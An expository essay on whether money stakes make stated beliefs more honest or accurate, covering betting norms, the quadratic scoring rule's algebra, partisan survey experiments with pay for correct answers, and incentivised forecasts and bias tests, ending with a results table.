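# Do monetary stakes make stated beliefs more honest or more accurate?

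## How payment is supposed to draw out a belief

To elicit a belief is to find out what someone thinks is true, or how likely they think it is. The simplest method is to ask. Economists have long distrusted the answers because most are "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker loses nothing if the statement is false. Their usual remedy is a stake, which is money that a person gains or loses depending on how a stated belief turns out. Experimenters attach stakes to quiz answers and to guesses in laboratory games. Traders stake money in prediction markets, where the price of a contract on an event serves as a running estimate of its probability. People also bet one another privately on elections, inflation and, in recent years, whether artificial intelligence will kill everyone. The everyday version is the challenge to "put your money where your mouth is", usually made to someone whose prediction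 the challenger doesn't believe.

A challenge to bet mixes two aims, honesty and accuracy. Honesty is the match between what a person reports and what they believe, while accuracy is the match between what they report and what is true or happens. A party loyalist who privately expects her candidate to lose but tells a pollster he will win is dishonest, but her report is accurate if he wins. Someone who sincerely believes the Earth is flat is honest but wrong, and will willingly bet on it. The economist Bryan Caplan combines the two aims in *The Silence of the Bets* (Bet On It), where he sums up the case for betting by saying that bets are a very good way to discover what people think and to work out who is right. These are separate claims, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

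A stake might help in four ways. First, it might deter insincere answers. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, mentions two reasons people misreport: some want to look more confident than they are, as a salesperson does, and some state beliefs that excuse their own selfish behaviour. Money deters misreporting if it outweighs the benefit of misreporting, which makes the answer more honest without changing the belief.

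A monetary stake might also make people try harder. Someone who could lose money by answering carelessly may search their memory or do the calculation first, and this changes the belief itself, probably for the better. Healy lists this among the arguments for paying, then asks whether experimenters want it. Often they will not, because they want to measure the beliefs people already hold. For example, paying voters to think harder about unemployment could change the very opinions a researcher is trying to measure.

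Stakes also affect who answers, because people who know that they know little can decline to bet. The average answer among those who stay in improves, even though nobody becomes more honest or better informed. Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, relies on this selection to answer the worry that fools will dominate a betting market. He argues that people enter only where they think they have special insight or something to insure, and that most of those who try commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year.

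Finally, stakes give more weight to confident people. Each answer in an opinion poll counts once, whereas a more confident trader in a market can buy more and move the price further. This improves accuracy if the more confident traders also know more, and reduces it otherwise. Hanson defends the extra influence on the grounds that traders must risk losing it in order to use it.

The setting determines which of these mechanisms can operate. A compulsory quiz that pays the same for each right answer can work only through deterrence and effort. An open market can work through all four, so it may forecast well without making its traders more honest.

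### The case for betting, and Noah Smith's reply

In the autumn of 2012 the statistician Nate Silver, then a *New York Times* blogger, gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election. The television host Joe Scarborough, who considered the race 50–50, called him a partisan joke. Silver offered to bet him $1,000, later $2,000, that Obama would win, with the winner to give the money to the American Red Cross, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. The newspaper's public editor scolded Silver for offering the bet.

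The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) that the newspaper should have required the bet. He reasoned that betting costs more to a person who is bluffing than to one who means it, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. The public editor seems to have worried that a wager gives a forecaster an interest in the result. Tabarrok replied that Silver need not take the Obama side. Silver ought to accept either side at the odds his model implied, then between 3 and 4 to 1, and a coin toss could settle which. Tabarrok thought it would be better still for the newspaper to bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, choose the side at random, and tell him which only after the election.

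Hanson had made a larger proposal two decades earlier. He complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and eloquent, and only loosely for being right. He wanted scientists to bet on how current controversies will eventually be resolved, in markets he called idea futures. He cited a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians excluded by the medical schools challenged their rivals to divide several hundred poor patients by lot, treat half each, count the funerals, and bet 300 florins on the result. He also gave the example of Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists accepted it. With a market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1–4 odds, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. His critics would have had to let that figure stand or bet enough money to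 push it down.

Caplan turned the idea into a code of personal conduct. A signatory to Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012) promises to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant" when challenged, and to give a probability whenever anyone asks for one. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan compares one win to one tennis match, which a player can win by luck, and a long record to a ranking. He had then won 14 bets out of 14. Such a record is evidence about accuracy only when the odds are given too. A bettor would win 14 even-money bets by luck about once in 16,000 tries, but would win 14 bets on things that were each 90% likely nearly a quarter of the time. Even when the odds are given, the record covers only the bets the bettor chose to make.

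The best-known reply came from Noah Smith, another economist who liked the idea. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) describes a bet he had made with Brad DeLong, at 50 to 1, that American inflation would pass 5% by July 2015. Anyone who saw only that bet would conclude that Smith put the chance above roughly 2%. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec, at 25 to 1, that inflation would stay under 5%. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 pizza dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it did not, he would owe DeLong one and win one from Chovanec. He could not lose overall, so nobody could infer from his bets what he expected of inflation.

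Smith argues that a bet is one asset among everything else a person owns and cares about. A saver with cash in the bank loses from inflation, and may bet on inflation to offset the loss. Someone who dreads a candidate's victory may bet on her as consolation. Economists call this hedging, and it is a problem in laboratory experiments too. People also bet for reasons unrelated to the payoff. Smith says he made the first bet largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse for a good pizza, and the second so that he could write about it. He ends by endorsing a tweet from Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger: "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing."

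Tabarrok conceded the example but denied that it was typical. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily", because bettors have no way to cancel most private bets with an opposite bet elsewhere. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and no market offers the other side of that bet. Caplan disputed the premise. He argues in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that nobody can infer a stranger's opinion on economic policy from his investments, let alone his opinion on the Fermi paradox, because people make such decisions separately. They choose a savings plan by rule of thumb and leave it alone for years, but they think about inflation when they bet on it.

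Cowen had a good answer to this, based on Caplan's own academic theory. The theory holds that people reason more carefully the more they personally stand to lose from being wrong, so small wagers should be the least likely to reveal considered beliefs. Cowen likens them to cheering for a sports team. He also worried that an obligation to bet would discourage ideas as well as nonsense. Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, that it penalizes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism. Hanson had made a similar distinction between offering an interesting idea and insisting that everyone agree with it.

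This dispute is mostly about how ordinary people behave, so argument alone is unlikely to settle it. Smith has shown that a bet can fail to reveal a belief, but not that this happens often, and his own example required two counterparties and some ingenuity. Tabarrok says that even small bets change what people say. If they do, the change does not show that the new answers are more honest. People may have thought harder, become cautious about losing money, or found a more precise wording. Tabarrok counts more precise wording as a benefit in itself, since two people cannot bet until they agree on what would decide the bet.

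### What an accepted bet shows

Suppose someone offers Ann odds of 4 to 1 against rain on Monday, so she risks $1 and wins $4 if it rains. If she thinks the probability of rain is *p*, her expected gain is 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. If she accepts, an observer can infer that she puts the probability above 20%, but not whether she puts it at 21% or 95%. In general, someone who risks $1 to win $*k* shows a probability above 1/(*k* + 1), and whoever takes the other side shows one below it. Silver's offer to Scarborough named a single sum, so it was apparently an even-money bet. It showed only that Silver put Obama's chance of winning above 50%, not that he believed the 73.6% figure that had started the argument.

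Even the inequality assumes that money is Ann's only motive and that she has nothing else riding on the weather. If she dislikes risk, she will want a probability well above 20% before she accepts, so accepting still implies that her probability is above 20%, but refusing doesn't show that it is below. If she enjoys gambling, she may accept at 15%. As a reader noted in an online discussion of *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a bet shows that the bettor expects to be better off for making it. Another recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes so that he would at least win something if his life's work proved empty. Hanson pointed out in 1990 that some beliefs will hardly attract bets at all. He thought few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, or that nuclear war will destroy most of civilisation, even if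 they believed it. Bets on human extinction have the same problem.

Refusals to bet are even weaker evidence, because a sincere person can have several reasons to decline. Caplan's claim in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option* that people who will not bet at all know, deep down, that they do not know what they are talking about seems too strong. Hanson himself advises declining when a stranger proposes a bet on an oddball subject, since the offer is a sign that the stranger knows something. A contributor to Econlib compares the challenge to boys daring another boy to pull a girl's ponytail and calling him afraid when he won't, though he may just be polite. Dourado points out in *Some points on betting* that Cowen, who has more than twenty times Dourado's Twitter following, must face a tiring number of challenges.

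An observer who wants more than an inequality can offer more bets. Healy (2026), in a companion lecture of *ExpEcon Methods*, starts with a choice between $100 if an event happens and $100 if it does not, which shows which side of 50% a person's belief lies on. Healy then adds a third option, $75 for certain. A person who cares only about expected money will bet on the event if their belief is above 75%, bet against it if their belief is below 25%, and take the sure $75 in between. Each further option narrows the range. Tabarrok's demand that Silver take either side identifies the exact belief in one step, because a person willing to bet both for and against at the same odds must hold the probability that those odds imply. But such a person expects to gain nothing from either bet, and anyone even slightly averse to risk will turn both down.

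Some philosophers went further and defined belief partly in terms of betting. Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, started from the old practice of measuring a belief by the lowest odds a person will accept, but he thought money too crude a measure and rebuilt the method on preferences in general. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet paying one unit if the event happens. On a strict version of this view, the question of honesty nearly disappears, because there is no inner belief for the betting price to misstate. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected with the case of a Zen monk who has no preferences. He is indifferent between winning and losing, so no bet or choice can measure his beliefs, yet he can still think that rain is more likely than snow. If this case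 is coherent, belief is distinct from readiness to bet, which is evidence of belief only when we know what the person wants.

### The quadratic score

With enough options on the menu, a person's choice amounts to naming a probability. Experimenters therefore ask for the probability directly and pay by a formula. The formula has to be a proper scoring rule, under which a person who maximises expected payment does best by reporting their true belief. The oldest is the quadratic score, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the squared difference between the outcome and the reported probability. A forecaster who reports 70% is penalised 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

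To see why this is proper, let *p* be what the person believes and *q* what the person reports. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so a person does best by reporting their true belief, whatever it is.

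The squaring matters because a formula without it can reward exaggeration. Suppose the formula instead paid *q* dollars if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it does not. Someone who believes the event is 70% likely would expect to earn 58 cents by reporting 70% and 70 cents by reporting 100%. Anyone whose belief is above 50% would expect to earn the most by reporting 100%, and anyone whose belief is below 50% by reporting 0%.

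The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), creates the incentive for effort. It is largest at 50% and shrinks as the belief approaches 0 or 1. If the payment is $1 minus the penalty, a person at 50% expects to lose 25 cents. If an hour's research would move that person to either 10% or 90%, the expected loss falls to 9 cents. The research therefore earns 16 cents in expectation, and a person who values the hour at more than that will skip it and honestly report 50%. The reward for honesty is also small, since shading a report by ten percentage points costs (0.1)², or one cent, in expectation.

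The same algebra shows a weakness in Tabarrok's blind bet. Suppose that the two sides share a $1 pot, with the backer of Obama putting in *q* and the opponent 1 − *q*, where *q* is Silver's published probability. If a coin decides which side Silver gets, his expected gain is zero for every *q*, because one side gains whatever the other loses. A forecaster who cares only about expected money therefore has no reason to publish an honest figure. A forecaster who dislikes risk does have a reason, because the honest figure minimises the typical size of the win or loss. The expected square of that amount is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is the quadratic penalty again. Letting a well-informed critic choose the side would give both kinds of forecaster a reason to be honest, since the critic would pick whichever side the error had underpriced.

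With an ordinary quadratic payment, dislike of risk does the opposite and pulls reports away from the truth. Take a person who believes that an event has a 10% chance and who receives $1 minus the penalty. An honest report pays 99 cents if the event does not happen and only 19 cents if it does. A report of 17% pays 97 cents and 31 cents. The higher report lowers the expected payment by about half a cent and makes the bad case much less bad. For a person who values money by its square root, a standard textbook way to represent moderate risk aversion, the best report is the one that maximises

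0.1 × √(1 − (1 − *q*)²) + 0.9 × √(1 − *q*²),

and that is about 17%. In mirror image, a person who believes 90% should report about 83%. Only at 50% is there no distortion. Reports drift toward the middle, and for rare events the drift is large in proportion: by the same calculation, a person who believes 1% does best to report about 3.6%. Nobody in this example is careless or insincere in the ordinary sense. The payment itself has made a false report the sensible one.

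Healy reviews the proposed fixes. L. J. Savage, who worked out much of the theory in 1971, suggested making the payments very small, reasoning that people should hardly mind risk over pennies. That works if they think of the pennies as part of their whole wealth. But someone who applies the square root to the payment alone, separately from their wealth, will report 17% whether the top prize is $1 or $1,000. Small payments also weaken an already slight reward for honesty. Other economists estimate each person's attitude to risk separately and correct the reports afterwards, so the corrected belief is only as good as the estimate. Savage also suggested paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that the person ends up either with the prize or without it and there is no intermediate sum to prefer. Economists developed that suggestion into the binarized scoring rule, which applies the quadratic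 formula to the chance of winning.

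## Partisan quizzes: do people answer differently when paid to be right?

A quiz question with a known answer doesn't need an elaborate scoring rule. The experimenter can pay only for right answers, and can do so the same day. Quizzes also come close to isolating the effect of payment on honesty, because people who hear about the payment seconds before answering have no time to learn anything new, though they may try harder to remember.

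Most of these experiments took place in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts as well as policy. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, give an example from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980. In a national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The other strong Democrats may have missed the news, or some may have known it but not wanted to credit a Republican president. The second case would be expressive responding, which means showing loyalty or attitude by giving an answer one does not believe.

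### The two experiments of 2015

Prior and his co-authors asked national samples of Americans five questions about the economy, on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. They surveyed 618 people in autumn 2004 and 1,511 in spring 2008, both while George W. Bush was president. Respondents had about a minute per question and no "don't know" option. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each right answer. In 2008, a third of the sample earned $2 for each right answer, and another third was not paid but read an appeal stressing how important accurate answers were to the research.

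The researchers separated errors that favored the respondent's party from errors that did not. For a Republican, guessing unemployment too low was a favorable error and guessing it too high was an unfavorable one. Among unpaid partisans, 39.6% of answers were favorable errors and 28.1% were unfavorable, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment cut the bias by nearly half, to 6.1 points, but the estimate is rough. The 5.4-point fall has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as ten points.

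The unpaid appeal reduced bias about as much as payment did, which counts against the view that people take their answers seriously only when money is at stake. In 2008 the bias was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, by Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), reports two similar experiments. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it suited Republicans, whether or not it was true, and measured the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. In the first experiment, part of a large 2008 election survey, each right answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The gap shrank from 11.8% of the scale to 5.3%, according to a review by Malka and Adelman (2022), *Expressive Survey Responding*. An appeal for accuracy, much like Prior's, did not significantly reduce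 it. The second experiment, run in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, offered cash payments of randomly varied size. Payment for right answers shrank the gap from 14.5% to 5.8%, and larger payments generally shrank it more.

So both teams found that small sums remove about half of a modest partisan gap. They disagree about whether the sums are necessary.

### Payment for "don't know"

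If a quiz pays a dollar only for right answers, a partisan who doesn't know the unemployment rate and guesses in her party's favour has no reason to stop, because a wrong guess costs her nothing. Bullock and his co-authors therefore paid some of the 2012 respondents for answering "don't know" as well as for right answers.

Paying people for right answers, and a smaller amount for "don't know", gives them a reason to reveal what they know and admit what they don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a right answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 25 cents. A partisan who knows that the right answer reflects badly on her party will still give it to earn the dollar. One who thinks her guess has a 10% chance of being right expects to earn only 10 cents from it, so she does better to say that she doesn't know.

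When respondents were offered both payments, the partisan gap fell to 2.8%. They chose "don't know" close to half the time. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but "often recognize their own lack of knowledge".

The gap could have shrunk even if few of these people had been lying before. The researchers scored every "don't know" as the average of the scale, which favours neither party. If half of each party answers "don't know" and everyone else answers as before, the gap halves, which is roughly the fall from 5.8% to 2.8%. Malka and Adelman object that many who took the "don't know" money would otherwise have offered a sincere best guess, based on trust in their own party. The experiment also had an unpaid group with a "don't know" option, but the published article did not analyse it. Comparing that group with the paid one would have shown how much of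 the drop came from the money and how much from the option itself.

### Rumours, climate change and the pandemic

One of the questions Bullock's team asked was about the cost of servicing the national debt, which few people argue about. Payment and other methods of encouraging honest answers have had less success on more contested subjects.

In *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, Berinsky (2017) asked Republicans whether Barack Obama is a Muslim, and Democrats whether members of the federal government had advance knowledge of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He tried several ways of encouraging sincere answers, but did not pay cash for correct ones. He reports null results for all of them, with about as many people endorsing the rumours as without the encouragement.

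Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, offered money for correct answers and also let people search for information before answering. They asked about heated subjects, such as whether scientists agree that humans are warming the climate and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Without payment, most of the partisan gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points. Payment reduced them by about a third on average, leaving most of the disagreement in place. Malka and Adelman stress that this is a smaller share than the 2015 experiments removed. But it amounts to 10 to 17 points, which is roughly the size of the entire gap in the earlier quizzes, as far as the different scales can be compared.

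Peterson and Iyengar asked five questions about the origins, risks and consequences of COVID-19 and found partisan gaps of up to 50 points. Paying people 25 cents or a dollar per right answer did not seem to narrow these gaps. On other subjects in the same survey, where the gap averaged 32 points, the smaller payment narrowed the gap by 9 points and the larger one by 6, so there was no sign that paying more made answers more honest.

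In April 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and his co-authors instead asked people to predict the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States that month, and offered some of them a reward for accuracy. Democrats predicted more cases than Republicans did, and the reward did not narrow the difference. Location data from millions of mobile phones also showed less social distancing in Republican-voting counties, even after adjusting for likely confounding factors. This is better evidence of sincerity than the survey result alone, because people were taking health risks that matched their stated beliefs. However, when the same survey asked people to predict Trump's approval rating for handling the pandemic, payment greatly reduced the partisan difference, so their unpaid answers to that question seem to have been partly cheering.

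Newer work has not produced a single figure that fits every topic. Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles, covering 242 survey questions, in the *American Political Science Review*. On average, cheerleading accounted for about a quarter of partisan survey bias, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. That average is compatible with half on obscure economic statistics and nothing on the pandemic. Results on economic questions also do not always match those of 2015. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* on a study suggesting that Republicans and Democrats sincerely differed in how they saw the economy after Trump's 2024 victory. The trial registry entry for *Monetary Incentive Effects on Partisan Disbelief* describes an American experiment with 1,500 people,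 planned for February 2026, on whether payment changes how ignorant partisans think the other side is.

### Why a gap might shrink

Payment may narrow the gap between partisans' answers because people stop pretending, but also because they think harder or work out which answer the researcher will pay for.

Prior found that payment reduced flattering errors by 4.8 points but left unflattering errors at about 28%. If payment had simply made people try harder, both kinds should have fallen, because carelessness favours neither party. Payment and the appeal also reduced bias mainly among people who were well informed about politics, and made no difference to those who knew little. Expressive responding would produce this pattern, since only people who know the answer can withhold it. But so might a more specific kind of effort. A well-informed Democrat who cannot remember the unemployment rate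 may, without lying, lazily reason that it must be high because a Republican is in office, then think again when offered $2 for a correct answer.

The appeal for accuracy left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 33.5% against 33.2% without it. Flattering errors fell by 3.4 points and unflattering errors rose by 3.2, so people were mostly swapping one mistake for the opposite one. They seem to have known that they leaned toward their party without knowing the correct answer. In a supplementary analysis, Bullock's team also found that payment brought the parties closer together without making their answers more accurate. *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, a recent article by Graham and Yair, reports a similar result for telling facts from opinions. These methods can still be useful for measuring honesty, but a smaller partisan gap is poor evidence that people are closer to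 the truth.

One experiment, which paid no one, asked a question that took almost no effort to answer. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017, labelled only "Image A" and "Image B", and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's plainly was. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the other picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of non-voters. Because the answer was visible in the photographs, it is hard to explain that difference except as cheering for their own side, though the other 85% of Trump voters showed little sign of it.

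The remaining explanation, that payment makes people less honest, is the most damaging to the whole method. Suppose a Republican is certain that millions of people voted illegally in 2016, and equally certain that professors deny it. If a professor offers her a dollar for the correct answer and she wants the money, she will say what she thinks the professor believes, and the partisan gap will shrink even though her own belief hasn't changed.

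If paid respondents often gave the answers they thought academics believed, Republicans' answers should move more than Democrats' on most disputed questions. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) consider this an unlikely explanation when a quiz has equal numbers of questions that suit each party. Malka and Adelman think it may still explain part of the result of a repeat experiment in which Bullock's team asked only about unemployment during Obama's first term. Paying for right answers reduced the partisan gap there from 36.6% to 23.4% of the scale. I would also count the COVID-19 results against this as a general explanation, except that some respondents may have had no clear idea what researchers believed about such a new disease.

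A cleaner solution is to let people bet on something that has not happened yet, so that the outcome will show who was right. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, did this with the claim that fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election. In late November 2020 they asked 1,049 people, nearly all Republicans, who would be president on 21 January. They then let each person choose between two tickets in a draw for $100, one that paid only if Trump was president that day and one that paid only if Biden was. With no money at stake, 26.6% of Republicans named Trump, while 20.9% chose the Trump ticket. About a fifth of those who predicted Trump therefore seem not to have thought he was more likely than Biden to be president.

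In July 2021, when a rumour held that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August, they ran a larger test with a $500 draw. In the first test, everyone had answered both with and without money at stake, and might have taken the repeated question as a hint. This time they randomly assigned people to one or the other. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted Trump's return without money and 14.5% with it. The margin of error doesn't rule out a fall of a fifth here as well, but when the unpaid group then chose tickets too, the share fell only from 14.9% to 13.8%.

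Graham and Yair conclude that large majorities of those who made these predictions meant them. They are probably right, with two reservations. First, a $500 prize shared among 4,885 entrants is worth about ten cents each, which may not be enough to overcome a strong wish to cheer for their own side. Second, about 8% of Democrats also bet that Trump would return, and few of them can have done so out of loyalty. Some people presumably clicked at random or misread the question, and some Republicans must have done the same. The true share of sincere believers could therefore be well below 14.5%, even if hardly anyone was pretending.

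### Public claims about risk

People who make public claims about danger often have a side too. A company may want its product to sound safe, and a campaigner may want a threat to seem imminent. The quizzes give some reason to suspect exaggeration in such cases. They give less support to the common assumption that one's opponents secretly know better, because most of the disagreement on the most contested questions remained when people were paid for correct answers.

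Someone speaking publicly also has more to lose by disagreeing with their party than an anonymous respondent does. Malka and Adelman argue that, for a committed partisan, the paid admission in a private survey is the cheap talk, because it doesn't hurt their standing among friends. They point out that unpaid answers in Bullock's experiments were more closely related to how people voted than paid answers were. People can also concede a fact and keep their conclusion, as someone who loses a bet about a risk can. When Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood showed partisans data that went against their views, those who read the data correctly tended to dismiss the evidence as not credible.

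The size of a stake matters less than how much the speaker's own words affect the payoff. The economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid people for correct answers to political questions, with payment depending on the person's own answer in some cases and on a majority vote in others. The partisan gap was about 5 points when people answered alone and about 13 when they voted. Most public claims about risk resemble the vote, since a single statement seldom decides what happens to the person who makes it. In a personal bet, the speaker's own claim does decide whether they win or lose the sum at stake.

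Graham and Yair found that among people who endorsed the claim of a stolen election, about as many merely thought it plausible as were confident of it. If a survey requires everyone to give a probability, it will collect the same mixture, and readers can't tell from the number alone whether a respondent has studied the question or picked something that sounded right. It helps to let people decline to answer and to ask how sure they are.

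Long-range forecasts are harder to score than quiz answers. A researcher can look up the unemployment rate and pay within minutes. If someone puts the chance of a disaster in the next thirty years at 10%, nobody can score that answer today, and a single outcome will not prove it right or wrong. Even in the bets on Trump's return, the closest of these experiments to a real forecast, people only had to pick a side, and the bets ran for less than two months.

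## Surveys and high-stakes tests: does payment buy accuracy?

Hardly anyone has a reason to lie about how much German schools spend per pupil. If paying for correct answers to such a question improves them, the most likely explanation is that people tried harder. If it doesn't, either they were already trying or trying doesn't help. Nonpartisan questions are therefore a better test than the partisan quizzes of whether payment makes people more accurate.

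### Looking up the answer

Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, added a payment for accuracy to a representative survey about education, which 3,696 people in Germany took online in 2017. Everyone earned tokens worth about 70 euro cents for finishing. For each of two questions, a randomly chosen group could earn about 50% more by giving a "roughly correct" answer. One question was about average monthly earnings, for people with no professional qualification and for university graduates, and the other was about yearly spending per pupil in public schools. The range accepted as roughly correct was wide. The true spending figure was €7,400, and any answer between €1,332 and €13,468 won the money.

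When people were asked about earnings, the offer of payment made them take about 20 seconds longer but did not make their answers more accurate. On school spending, the offer raised the share of answers in the winning range from 37% to 50% and the share within 10% of the true figure from 3% to 7%, although it did not reduce the average error by a statistically significant amount. About two weeks later, the researchers asked the question again without offering payment. People who had received the earlier offer were still more accurate, apparently because they had learned something.

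The answers make it fairly clear that many people in the paid group searched Google. Their answers bunched at €6,000, €6,300, €6,500 and €6,700, which all appeared among the top Google results for the wording of the question. In the paid group, 277 people gave a figure from those results, compared with 50 in the unpaid group. The average earnings figures were much harder to find online because the researchers had calculated them from census data.

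To check this explanation, the researchers ran another experiment in 2018 with 4,046 new respondents and no payment for accuracy. They told a randomly chosen group that they could search the internet for the question on school spending. The share who said they had searched rose from 1% to 15%. The share of answers within the earlier experiment's winning range rose by 9 points, and the share within 10% of the truth rose by 5 points, similar to the increases with payment.

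Searching probably explains only part of the effect. Payment raised the share of people giving a Google figure by about 12 points, but some of these additional people would have guessed within the wide winning range anyway. If they would have done so as often as everyone else, searching accounts for about seven points of the 13-point gain. More careful answering may explain some of the rest, since payment also cut the share of answers below €100 from 16% to about 10%.

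In a 2016 survey of 3,124 respondents, researchers told some of them that it was very important to answer as accurately as possible. This did not improve their answers about school spending, although a similar appeal in the partisan quizzes had reduced bias about as much as money did. The two results are compatible because partisans can stop favoring their party without learning anything new, whereas people who don't know what a school spends can't correct their answers just by wanting to be accurate.

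When payment leads people to look up answers on Google, it changes the beliefs that researchers usually want to measure. Grewenig and colleagues conclude that unpaid questions are a sound way to measure such beliefs.

### Paying for an inflation forecast

Survey respondents can look up expert forecasts of next year's inflation, but not the rate itself. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 Americans in September 2024 to forecast inflation over the following year. Half could earn a bonus for the accuracy of this forecast, payable a year later, and half could not. A perfect forecast would earn $10, and each percentage point of error would halve the bonus, so a forecast two points out would earn $2.50. One of the groups without the bonus received a flat $6 instead, $2 at once and $4 a year later. The researchers set the bonus so that people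 could expect to earn about the same under either scheme. Comparing the two therefore separates the effect of tying pay to accuracy from the effect of the amount paid.

The average forecast was 6.1% without the bonus and 2.7% with it. Inflation was then about 2.5%, and professional forecasters expected 2.1%. The standard deviation of people's forecasts also fell, from 23.8 to 17.0 percentage points. Both standard deviations are large because some answers were extreme, but the bonus changed ordinary answers too. The two sets of forecasts still differed after the researchers capped them at the 25th and 75th percentiles. People who could earn the bonus spent one to two minutes longer on a survey that otherwise took about nine and a half minutes, and 77% of them gave a whole number, compared with 91% of those who couldn't earn it.

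The researchers could not measure the actual error because the year's inflation figure was not yet available, so they used expert forecasts as a stand-in. If inflation turned out as the Federal Reserve expected, the people with the bonus would earn 24% to 49% more than the others would have earned under the same formula. Expert forecasts are a reasonable substitute, since professionals have forecast inflation better than households in the past, but the comparison measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy.

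The bonus formula may also have lowered the forecasts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance of 3% inflation and a 30% chance of 13%. Her average expectation is 6%, and she may well give that answer when there is no bonus. With the bonus, she would expect to earn about 90 cents by answering 6% and about $7 by answering 3%. The bonus would therefore halve her forecast without changing her beliefs.

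People may have searched for the answer here too. In a second round with 514 people, 15% of those with the bonus said they had consulted a source, compared with 8% of the others. If they were telling the truth, the difference is too small to explain such a large shift. Drobot and colleagues also argue that the bonus brought answers closer to people's genuine beliefs, because only forecasts made with it were related to spending plans. This evidence is weak because the margins of error are too wide to tell the two groups apart. A one-point higher inflation forecast went with 0.22 points more planned spending growth in one group and 0.11 in the other.

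### A month's income for a right answer

Thirty-odd cents and $10 are small sums, and many economists suspect that people would reason better if enough money were at stake. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in Nairobi, where a research budget can pay for much larger stakes relative to income. Each of 1,236 university students first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 ($130). The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

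The questions tested four well-known errors. One is base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is in the first place. In a typical example, people are told that 1% of women have breast cancer, a scan detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. They are then asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive scan has cancer. Of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. The answer is therefore 8 in 103, or just under 8%, but people usually give a much higher figure.

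The Wason task tests logic. Students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and had to choose which to turn over to check whether every even-numbered card was green on the other side. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card, but many people pick the green one. The researchers also used easier versions of both problems. One replaced the cards with drinkers in a bar who might be under age, and the other presented the cancer figures as counts of women, with a diagram.

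The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think of 10. The remaining questions tested anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Students derived a number from their phone number and year of birth, compared it with a quantity such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated that quantity.

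| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Correct with $130 bonus | Extra time with $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates, with counts and diagram | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | 14% | 30% |
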